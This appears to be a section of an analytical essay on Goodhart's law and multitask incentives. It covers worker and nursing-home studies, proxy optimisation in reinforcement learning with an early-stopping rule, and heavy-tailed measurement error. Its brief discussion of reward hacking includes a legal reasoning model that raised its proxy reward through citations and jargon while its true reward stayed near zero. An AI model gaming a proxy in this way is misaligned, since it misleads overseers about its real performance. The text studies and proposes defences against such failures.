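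If the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative and effort on one makes the other easier. If the last term of the cost is changed to −½ab, the same teacher puts in 14 and 12 units, so pay for basic skills also improves higher-order thinking.

### When weak incentives are best

The school has to decide how large α should be. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of one more unit of each kind of effort. Test scores also vary by chance, with variance σ², and r measures how much the teacher dislikes an uncertain income. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, if the teacher puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate is

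α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The numerator is the value of extra measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. Noisier scores increase the denominator and so lower the rate, because the school has to compensate the teacher for the risk.

The table gives the best rate for the teacher in the example, assuming scores contain no noise and a unit of measured effort is always worth 2 to the school.

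| Value of a unit of unmeasured effort | Tasks compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) | Tasks are independent (C₁₂ = 0) | Tasks are complements (C₁₂ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

When the tasks compete and unmeasured effort is worth 4, a fixed wage is best, even though the school values basic skills and can measure them perfectly. A rate of 3 would add four units of measured effort, worth 8, but remove two units of unmeasured effort, also worth 8. These changes cancel out, but the teacher's effort cost would rise by 6. If unmeasured effort is worth more than 4, the formula gives a negative rate, which penalises good test scores. If teachers can lower scores at no cost to themselves, they would do so to avoid the penalty, so the school does best with a rate of zero.

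The case for a fixed wage is even stronger when the burden of work depends only on total effort, however it is divided between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job with no attention to detail is worth nothing. A builder on a fixed fee will work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the owner can ask for a sensible balance. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on detail. The builder then puts all the hours into speed, the corner solution that linear returns produce. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

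This extreme result depends on the builder not caring which task an hour of work goes to. In the teacher's case, each task becomes more burdensome as teachers do more of it, regardless of how much they do of the others, so a small bonus shifts only a little effort. The result also depends on the builder being willing to do some work without a bonus, since otherwise the owner would have no voluntary effort to protect.

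Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that penalties for late completion are unusual in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can more easily specify and check quality. They acknowledge that this may also be because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make a deadline meaningless. Fast-food chains show a similar contrast. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. In the model, a strong sales bonus would lead a manager to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. These patterns in the contracts firms choose fit the theory, but they do not show whether workers neglect unmeasured tasks.

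An employer can also give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that extra effort on the measured tasks doesn't take time from the unmeasured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers and many small tasks should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a second job, with strong incentives only in the first.

### Speed and defects in Chinese factories

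Testing the theory directly requires data on work that the employer does not measure. Hong and colleagues collected such data by secretly inspecting the output of 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Their managers counted each person's output but checked at most 5% of products for defects and did not record who had made them.

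After a baseline period of three to eight hours, every worker had one round with a bonus and one without, each lasting six to eight hours. A randomly chosen half had the bonus first. The bonus paid a fixed amount for every unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than baseline output. In one session, the bonus added about 40% to a typical day's pay. In the round without a bonus, workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

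Output per hour rose by 25.6% over the baseline with the bonus and by 9.4% with the letter. The average defect rate, which is the share of possible mistakes that workers made, was 0.9% in the baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Hong and colleagues compared each worker's results across rounds and estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72.4% relative to the letter. The size of this effect is less reliable than its direction, because about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects and the researchers had to add a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms. They report that the choice of number did not affect their results.

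In the same comparison, the letter raised output, and defects did not change significantly. Workers could therefore produce somewhat more without becoming careless, and the larger loss of quality under the bonus was at least partly a response to what it paid for.

Relative to the letter, the bonus raised output by 29.0% among workers at factories that normally paid by the hour and by 3.7% among those at factories that normally paid by the piece. The defect rate rose by 97.0% among the hourly workers and did not change significantly among the piece-rate workers. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same contrast in the published version.

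Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limit. If so, the fact that defects did not change does not show that piece rates protect quality. The model predicts that workers on piece rates have already moved effort from quality to quantity, so a further bonus has less effort left to shift. The comparison between the two groups is also weaker than the one between the bonus and the letter, because the factories chose their own pay systems and the groups did different tasks.

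The experiment supports the prediction that workers neglect unmeasured quality, but not the claim that a fixed wage would have been better. Output rose so much with the bonus that the number of units minus defects also rose. The factories would have lost from the bonus only if its cost plus the harm from the extra defects exceeded the value of the extra units.

### Published and unpublished quality in nursing homes

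Ratings, like pay, can redirect effort. In April 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began publishing selected quality scores for nursing homes in six pilot states, and it extended the scheme nationwide in November. Lu used this gap in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* to compare homes in the pilot states with homes elsewhere, before and after April. The sample contained 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002.

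Some published scores improved. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from a typical level of 4.6%, and the share confined to bed also fell. Scores for depression, moving around and needing help with daily activities did not change significantly. Lu notes that some of these are very hard to improve, since even excellent nursing can't enable an immobile resident to wash and dress alone. Homes thus seem to have favoured the easier components even among the published ones.

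Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. Citations rose by 1.2 per inspection in the pilot states relative to the others. The increase was in citations for residents' quality of life and the home's administration, which the new scores did not cover. Citations for unpublished aspects of medical and nursing care hardly changed.

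Lu explains this difference by distinguishing complements from substitutes. The nursing work that raises published scores also improves some unpublished aspects of care, which may have offset the loss of attention to others. Quality of life and administration were more vulnerable to competition for staff time. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012), a related analysis of the same policy, found no evidence that homes devoted fewer resources to quality, which suggests that they moved effort between tasks instead of cutting it.

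The trends in citations were parallel before April, which makes it more likely that the policy caused the difference. But only six states adopted it early, so events specific to a few of them could have affected the estimates. Lu cautions against concluding that care became worse overall, because the published aspects may have mattered most to residents' health.

### When someone can see the unrewarded work

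Many studies have found little or no neglect of unrewarded tasks, and Hong and colleagues argue that this is often because the employer could see the work. Their best comparison is an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, where two members of the team, Tanjim Hossain and John List, tested a bonus for quantity on tasks for which managers could observe quality. They found no sign that workers sacrificed quality to produce more.

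A study of academic referees shows how visibility affects different parts of a single job. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees for the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports before a deadline. The referees became much faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not fall. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know the referees' names, became slightly shorter.

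In both cases, the formal reward omitted quality, but the worker still had a reason to maintain it. A referee may want the editor's good opinion, and a factory worker may want to keep the job. The paid measure is then only part of what the worker is trying to maximise. In a study of windscreen fitters on piece rates, the company gave them an explicit reason to maintain quality by requiring them to redo faulty installations at their own cost.

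Besides visibility, another possible explanation is that the tasks are complements, as when better classroom discipline helps pupils in every subject. This may be why experiments in Kenya and India found that performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming the unrewarded measures. Other null results are weak evidence about whether people neglect unrewarded tasks. One study of American health insurers found that performance pay had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects of care, so there was no sign of extra effort on the rewarded aspects that could have displaced effort on the others.

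Observing a task only some of the time may protect it only at those times. Lu (2023), in *Residents at Risk*, told a US Senate committee that American nursing homes have received star ratings since 2008 and that these depend heavily on inspectors' citations. The ratings therefore cover many aspects of care that the scores of 2002 left out. But Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes improve several core aspects of their work for an inspection and reverse nearly all these changes as soon as it ends. The ratings still help to identify which homes are better, but they are unlikely to show how good care is on an ordinary day.

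### Why people stop short of the extreme

Even with a generous bonus, the Chinese workers avoided more than 98% of possible mistakes. The omitted component therefore stayed far above its minimum, whereas the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem reduces it to that minimum.

Part of the reason is that people stop when more effort is no longer worth the pay. They may therefore never reach the most harmful stage of optimisation, which for the recommendation system was the last 1% increase in the proxy. A large enough bonus, however, would make that last 1% worth the effort.

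People may also care about the unrewarded work or want to return a favour. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which data-entry workers given a higher fixed wage made fewer errors but didn't work any faster. In another, workers on a high piece rate improved their quality even though it didn't affect their pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder relies on the same kind of goodwill but loses it entirely when a bonus makes one task more profitable than another. These experiments suggest that a generous reward for one task can sometimes increase goodwill towards the rest.

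Professional norms and a charitable mission did not prevent the shift in the nursing homes Lu studied. The 1,035 nonprofit homes in the sample started with fewer citations than for-profit homes, but they responded to the published scores in much the same way. Nonprofits that received a larger share of their income from donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished aspects of care. This finding is less certain because only 542 of the nonprofits reported their donations.

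## How the failure relates to Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks the true objective stops tracking it once people optimise the proxy hard. The law doesn't explain why this happens. One explanation is that the components share a budget, so once the budget is fully spent, an optimiser can raise the measured components only by lowering the others. Other causes can produce the same pattern, some of them even when the objective has only one component.

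### Why the proxy looks good at first

Wentworth wrote *Constructing Goodhart* in response to a request for a model in which optimising a proxy gives worse results than not optimising at all. The obvious model, in which the proxy equals the true objective plus random error, usually doesn't produce this result. If the error is unrelated to the true objective and stays roughly the same size, the option with the highest proxy score is overrated but still better on average than options with lower scores.

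Wentworth models the nail factory with a diagram of causes. The number of nails would be a safe proxy if it were a bottleneck, meaning that every path from inputs such as the machines and the mould to the nails' economic value ran through it. But size and strength lie on parallel paths, and shrinking the mould raises the count while making the nails smaller.

Parallel paths alone don't guarantee harm. A factory that began with a mould of random size might be making giant, useless nails, and a smaller mould would then improve both the number of nails and their size. In a randomly designed factory, a change that raises the count is as likely to help the other qualities as to damage them. A perfect factory isn't a useful example either, because any change would make it worse.

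Wentworth expects that people in real factories have already made the improvements that nobody objects to and reached the Pareto frontier. If so, real factories lie between these cases. The remaining disputes are between groups such as a sales department that wants more nails and a quality department that wants better ones, and their compromise is probably not the best point on the frontier.

Some organisations have enough slack to improve one component of an objective without worsening another. In the Chinese factories that Hong and colleagues studied, a letter of encouragement raised output without a significant change in defects.

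The starting point makes a large difference to the path. Take the quarter disc again, where x² + y² can be at most 2, the true value is x + y and the proxy is x:

| Starting point (x, y) | Value at the start | Value on reaching the edge | Highest value on the path | Value when x is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 1.2) | 1.70 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
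| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

On the edge, a small increase in x reduces y by x/y times as much. The path from (0.5, 0.5) reaches the edge at x = √1.75, or about 1.32, where y falls 2.6 times as fast as x rises, so the true value starts to fall immediately. When y reaches 0.1, it is falling 14 times as fast as x rises.

The path from (0.5, 1.2) reaches the edge at x = 0.75, where a small increase in x reduces y by only 0.62 times as much. The true value keeps rising until x and y are both 1, then falls. This case corresponds to Wentworth's needlessly perfectionist factory, which benefits from some pressure to make more nails.

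Someone who chose x as a proxy by studying past outcomes would have had good evidence for it. Among outcomes spread evenly over the quarter disc, the correlation between x and the true value is about 0.59. But most of those outcomes lie inside the edge, so they provide little evidence about the trade-off that an optimiser will face at the edge.

### A geometric account from reinforcement learning

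In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe a similar turn in the training of agents. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For each state-action pair, they count how often the policy takes that action in that state, giving less weight to later steps. The expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that pair.

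The counts therefore behave like components in a weighted sum. The agent's time is the shared budget. The counts add up to the same total under every policy, so more of one action means less of another. The true reward is also linear in the counts, so diminishing returns can't explain any fall in it.

The counts that policies can achieve form a polytope, which is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions. At each corner is a policy that never chooses its actions at random. The proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction in this space, and training on the proxy moves the policy roughly as follows:

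1. The policy starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both rise.
2. The policy reaches a face and can go no further in that direction. It turns and moves along the face, in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.
3. The new direction may point away from the true reward, in which case the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.
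4. The policy meets further faces and turns at each of them, until it reaches the highest proxy score.

The true reward can fall at a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. The same test works on the quarter disc's curved edge. The proxy x and the true value x + y are 45° apart. The path from (0.5, 0.5) meets the edge where the perpendicular is 21° from the proxy, and the true value falls. The path from (0.5, 1.2) meets it where the perpendicular is 58° from the proxy, and the true value keeps rising.

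After each change of direction, the proxy rises more slowly for the same distance moved, and the next change is more likely to be harmful. This is why Karwowski and colleagues expect more failures under stronger optimisation pressure. They expect fewer when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions.

To test how often the true reward falls, they generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They controlled optimisation pressure by limiting how strongly the agent favoured high-scoring actions. At zero pressure the agent acted at random, so every path began inside the polytope.

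Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and they call the effect common but not universal. The figure includes falls of any size and comes from random rewards in toy environments, so it's a poor guide to how often carefully designed rewards fail. It does show that a misdirected proxy often causes no such fall, even under full optimisation pressure.

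### Stopping before the true reward falls

A designer who knows that the true reward is at most an angle θ away from the proxy can stop training before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues divide how much the proxy rises per unit of distance by how much it would rise if the policy could move straight in the proxy's direction. Training should stop at the first step where this ratio is below sin θ. No possible true reward within the angle θ can have fallen before that step, but continuing would lower at least one of them.

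In the quarter disc, θ is 45° and sin θ is about 0.71. The ratio is 1 inside the disc and y/√2 on the edge. An optimiser that starts at (0.5, 0.5) reaches the edge where the ratio is 0.35, which is below 0.71, so it stops there with a value of 1.82. An optimiser that starts at (0.5, 1.2) reaches the edge where the ratio is 0.85, so it continues along the edge until y falls to 1 and stops at the best outcome.

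The rule is less useful when the designer misjudges the angle. Overestimating it wastes some possible gains. For example, an estimate of 60° would stop the second path at the edge, with a value of 1.95 instead of 2.00. Underestimating the angle removes the protection, and an estimate of 10° would let both paths continue until y was about 0.25 and the value had fallen to 1.64.

In the experiments, the rule prevented true reward from falling in every case, but it often resulted in much less true reward than optimising the proxy fully. The table shows the difference for one of the two training methods, and the other gave similar results.

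| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Plain grid | 31% | 22% |
| Grid with a marked path | 41% | 37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% |

The losses are large because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall, even if most of the others, including the actual one, would keep rising. In some runs, stopping early did leave the agent with more true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

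The method also requires the occupancy counts, which take a lot of computation to estimate in large environments. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* includes a second method, which looks for the policy with the best result under the least favourable true reward instead of stopping early. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a method of this kind. It trains a classifier to estimate how the policy's counts differ from those of a reference policy, then trains the policy against the worst-case reward.

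Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance when a proxy will break, because they cannot write down the true objective and so cannot measure how the proxy differs from it. They conclude that developers should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit the model's capacity. But without some estimate of that difference, it's hard to say how large a margin would be enough.

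Neth considers a less demanding rule, which is to stop when things are getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether the true value is rising or falling. It can't guarantee an improvement, since the value may fall from the first step. Institutions may also have legal reasons to continue. Even if they do stop, they lose value by stopping late. If the school that started at (0.5, 0.5) noticed the decline only after x had risen by 0.05 along the edge, the value would already have dropped from 1.82 to 1.71.

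### The four variants of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post by AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, proposes four variants of Goodhart's law and illustrates them with height as a proxy for basketball skill. Garrabrant later refined the variants with David Manheim.

| Variant | How the link between proxy and goal breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal | Height helps, but a random seven-foot person is probably not as good as the best player, who was 6′3″ when Garrabrant wrote |
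| Extremal | Very high proxy scores occur in conditions unlike those in which people observed the link | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Others with different goals exploit the proxy | Hopeful players lie about their height |

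The failure of a proxy with several components is closest to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two kinds. In one, a "change in regime", the goal equals the proxy plus one term up to a threshold, and the proxy plus a different term beyond it. The path from (0.5, 0.5) has this form, since the true value is x + 0.5 until x reaches 1.32, and x + √(2 − x²) after that.

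The other kind, "model insufficiency", covers cases where a plain sum is the proxy for an objective with diminishing returns and fits it only over the range people have observed.

Garrabrant's mathematical example of the extremal variant also depends on a boundary. In it, a proxy and a goal are positively correlated, but no outcome can lie outside a large circle. If someone draws a few random outcomes and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, its goal value tends to be good too. With enough draws, the boundary determines the result instead of the correlation, because the chosen outcome lies close to the point on the circle where the proxy is highest, and the goal there is near zero.

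The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. An organisation that starts at (1, 1) loses value from the first step, long before x reaches an unusual level. And an extremal failure can happen with only one component, as a commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* pointed out. Suppose the true objective is e^(−x²), which is highest at x = 0, and the proxy is the approximation 1 − x² + x⁴/2. The two are almost identical near x = 0, but farther away the proxy grows without limit while the true objective approaches zero.

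The failure does not require regressional error, since the disc example measures x exactly. Regressional error alone is usually not enough to cause the failure either. Garrabrant calls it the most benign variant, because when it is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that regressional error can do real harm if extreme errors are common enough, but the paper's model needs no trade-off between components.

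According to Garrabrant, the causal variant disappears if people choose among existing outcomes by their proxy scores instead of intervening to raise the proxy. The failure in the disc example does not disappear under this test. If outcomes are spread evenly over the disc, the average true value at a given x rises to 1.58 at x = 1.26, then falls to 1.41 as x approaches its maximum. Outcomes with a very high x can only have a small y, whether or not anyone caused them.

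Manheim and Garrabrant discuss goals that have causes the proxy misses, which fairly describes an omitted component. They classify the result as regressional or extremal. In their simple model, the missing cause varies independently of the proxy, so leaving it out only adds noise. But a shared budget makes the missing cause fall as the proxy rises. Causal knowledge can still reveal which ways of raising the proxy draw on the budget, as with the machines and the mould.

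The adversarial variant covers many of the cases in which people respond to pay. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when a regulator uses an incentive to add the proxy to someone else's goals, and that person then acts on the combined goals. The Chinese workers who made more defects when paid a bonus for quantity fit this description, though they need not have intended any harm. A school that divided its own hours by the same formula would neglect the same subjects with no second party involved. In a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim acknowledged that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others and needed more work.

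The several-component failure can occur under more than one variant, because the variants mix what breaks the link between proxy and objective with how the optimisation happens. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) proposes separating the two, as "mechanisms" and "processes". On that division, the shared budget is the mechanism, and selecting among candidates, intervening directly and paying someone else are processes that can trigger it. Manheim and Garrabrant also assume a single metric for simplicity, which leaves out trade-offs between components.

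### Why a gap alone does not imply harm

People use "Goodhart's law" both for the claim that a proxy differs from the true objective and for the claim that maximising the proxy makes things worse. Armstrong separates these claims in *All I know is Goodhart*. Let U be the true objective, P the proxy and W the gap, so that U = P + W. Suppose an agent knows P but not W, and considers each possible W exactly as likely as −W. The possible gaps then average to zero, so the agent's best policy is to maximise P, even though it knows that a gap exists.

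Armstrong illustrates this with another nail factory, where the true objective is the number of real nails and the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximised the pieces would make vast numbers of them and hardly any nails. If the true objective were instead twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, the gap between the proxy and the objective would be the same size with the opposite sign, but maximising the pieces would work extremely well. This second objective is a strange thing to want, and Armstrong's point is that people expect harm because of what they know about human goals. The gap alone doesn't show that maximising the proxy would be harmful.

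The disc example has a more natural mirror image, in which y is the time a school loses to disruption. The true value is then x − y instead of x + y, but the proxy is still x.

| Point on the path | x | y | True value if y is good (x + y) | True value if y is bad (x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reaching the edge | 1.32 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.82 |
| Along the edge | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.64 | 1.14 |
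| Highest x | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The optimiser takes the same path in both cases and reduces y to its minimum. If y is bad, this is the best outcome the school can achieve.

Maximising the proxy does harm in Armstrong's sense if the result is worse than some default, such as leaving things alone. This requires W to fall by more than P rises. In the disc example, where W is y, a school that starts at (1, 1) gains 0.41 in P and loses 1 in W, so it ends up worse off. A school that starts at (0.5, 0.5) gains 0.91 in P and loses only 0.5 in W, so it ends up better off.

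An agent that knew maximising the proxy would be harmful could rule out many possible gaps. The remaining ones would no longer cancel out, so the agent would have a reason to do something other than maximise P. How much this helps is uncertain. A commenter objected that the agent might find another policy that scores very high on the proxy and is just as bad, because knowing that one policy is harmful reveals little about others unless the gap has some known structure. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information can't do much. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that uncertainty about the objective does not fully solve even the regressional variant.

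Training can also widen the gap without lowering the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The paper presents this as the signature of Goodhart's law, but on Armstrong's distinction it demonstrates only the gap, because the optimisation didn't make the model better or worse by the true measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) similarly distinguishes between strengths of the effect.

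Armstrong returned to the question in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. Trivially, maximising a proxy does not serve the true objective better than maximising that objective itself. It is a substantive claim that the true objective eventually falls as the proxy is maximised, and for some pairs of proxy and objective it rises instead. Armstrong's natural example is someone who cares about average welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. Raising the proxy far enough must raise the average too.

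Commenters were not convinced. One expected average welfare to drop as a policy raised the weight on the worst-off from 90% to 100%. Others replied that the mirror-image objectives contain the proxy, so it unsurprisingly serves them well. People normally choose a proxy because it correlated with their goal in the past, and strong optimisation leads to conditions where there is no particular reason to expect that correlation to hold.

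This reply explains why the link between the proxy and the true objective might disappear, but losing that link would leave the true objective roughly where it was. Armstrong argues that we still need to explain why we would expect it to fall. A shared budget is one explanation, provided that the neglected components are good and optimisation has already raised them above their floors. The proxy then leaves out things people value, and the optimiser makes its gains by using them up.

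A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gave an example in which nobody games the proxy and nothing is random. The true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and a shared resource limits x + y to 20. Because y has always been 10, nobody has noticed that it matters. As x grows from 2 to 10, the true value rises from 22 to 30. Beyond that, increasing x reduces y, and the true value falls to 20 by the time x reaches 20.

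An optimiser that knew all of this except the weights and the size of the resource could not tell when to stop. It should never start if the resource had already run out, but should never stop if the resource had no limit. With different weights, such as a true value of 2x + y, the same path would raise the true value from 14 to 30 and then to 40, so it would be right to maximise the proxy all the way to the corner.

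## Measurement error, hidden causes and other independent confounders

Independent confounders are problems that would spoil a proxy even if the true objective had only one component. Scores may contain random error, two quantities may have moved together only because of a third, the optimiser may reach conditions nobody has observed, or people may cheat. In a composite proxy, these problems add to the effect of a shared budget. They often worsen the imbalance between components too, because an optimiser favours the component whose error inflates its score the most or whose score is easiest to fake.

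### Random error

Suppose a charity runs trials of many programmes, and each result is the programme's true quality plus random error. Quality and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results?* shows that a programme that scores 4 in such a trial has an expected quality of only 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, random error.

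The half comes from the equal spreads. In general, the expected true value V of an option with score U is

E[V | U] = U × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

where σ_V is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_X that of the errors. If true values vary three times as much as errors, the charity should believe 90% of the score, and if errors vary three times as much, only 10%. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results?* objected that halving therefore applies only when the two spreads are similar. If the best programme is 10 standard deviations better than the average one, a normal error hardly affects the estimate of its quality.

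In all these cases a higher score still means a higher expected value, so harder selection keeps helping.

### When the error has a heavy tail

This reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of those above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x², 64% of the errors above 4 are also above 5, and very high scores are mostly due to very large errors.

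Suppose an organisation scores n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact, except that one in a thousand contains a random error of thousands of points.

| Number of candidates | Chance that at least one score has an error | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
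| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | About 0 |

Searching through 100 candidates beats searching through 10, but searching through 10,000 is no better than picking one at random.

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that the organisation gains nothing from selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when it happens. Let the score be V + X, where the true value V and the error X are independent and V has a finite average. Selection keeps only options that score at least t. As t grows, the average true value returns to its level without selection if two conditions hold:

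- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and ensures that the catastrophe principle applies.
- Large true values are much rarer than large errors. The chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ for some p above 1, becomes negligible compared with the chance that X exceeds t.

The proof covers four ways an option can reach a very high score t. The true value could supply nearly all of it, but a large error is far more likely to. Both could be moderately large, but with heavy tails one huge error is more likely than two moderate contributions. The true value could be terrible and the error large enough to offset it, which is rarer still. The most likely case is an ordinary true value with a huge error. The tail of the error distribution is so flat near t that an error of t − 1 is hardly more likely than one of t, so a slightly better option is hardly more likely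 to reach the score.

A companion theorem gives the opposite result for thin tails. If the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows, and true values have no upper limit, selecting harder raises the average true value without limit. Normal errors are thin-tailed in this sense.

### When the correlation turns negative

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether a higher score still goes with a higher true value among the highest-scoring options.

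The answer depends on how far errors that pass a threshold typically exceed it. An option with true value g can reach a score of m only if its error is at least m − g, so a worse option needs a larger error.

- With normal errors, the typical excess shrinks as the threshold rises. Better options therefore still score higher on average, though the correlation slowly falls towards zero.
- With exponential errors, the excess is the same at every threshold. If true values lie between 0 and 1, the correlation falls to exactly zero once selection is strict enough.
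- With power-law errors, the excess grows with the threshold. Worse options therefore overshoot by more, and the correlation becomes negative.

For example, if the density of the error falls as 1/x⁴, errors above a threshold exceed it by half the threshold on average. Among options scoring at least 100, the average score is then 150 for those with a true value of 0 and 149.5 for those with a true value of 1.

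With power-law errors and bounded true values, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the average true value first rises with stricter selection, then drops sharply. As a rough guide, the drop starts when the fraction kept falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and true value before selection. Selection can safely be as strict as about the top half when the correlation is 0.9, and the top 14% when it is 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

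These thresholds don't carry over to other distributions. In one of their examples, true values and errors both follow power laws, but the errors have the heavier tail. The correlation then turns negative only when someone keeps about one option in four million. If the true values have the heavier tail instead, the correlation approaches 1.

The damage from independent error is also limited. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise that asks readers to show that selecting on V + X never lowers the average true value below its starting level. This holds because a better option needs less favourable error to pass any given cut-off, so passing is never evidence that an option is worse. Independent error can prevent optimisation from improving true value at all, but it cannot drive a component to its minimum as a shared budget does.

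### Is independent error realistic?

Thomas and Kwa say that real errors will not be independent of true values. When people rate research plans, they expect the ambitious plans to have both larger effects and larger rating errors, though some very good plans may be easier to judge, as when a computer can check a proof. They also acknowledge that "the error" may be an artificial quantity, since it is defined only as the difference between a plan's rating and its true value.

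Even when the error has thin tails, stricter selection can stop improving the true value if the error depends on that value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The measurement is exact for exceptional options, those with true values beyond ±1, and has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary ones. The error averages zero at every true value and has thin tails. Yet a score of 6 or more almost always belongs to an ordinary option with a lucky error, and the average true value at that cut-off is about 0.4. If the exceptional options had the same noisy measurement as the others, it would be about 1.3. Measuring the best options more accurately makes the selection worse because they no longer benefit from luck. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. It should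 approach 1, since the better ordinary options still pass more easily, but in either case it stops improving.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that error that depends on the true value can be far more harmful than independent error. In their worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. Strict selection then favours those options, and the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

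*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, works out two cases without independence. When true value and error are jointly normal, the average true value of options scoring above a high cut-off m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true value, b that of the error, and c their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. The true value then rises with the cut-off, even though its correlation with the score fades to zero among the options that remain.

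If the error varies more than the true value, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so the true value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of score. A shared budget can produce these numbers. Suppose the proxy is x, the true value is x + y, and each extra unit of x reduces y by 1.25 units on average. The error in the proxy is then −y, and the true value falls by 0.25 on average for each extra unit of x. An omitted component that draws on the same budget as the measured one is therefore a source of dependent error, which theorems about independent error do not cover.

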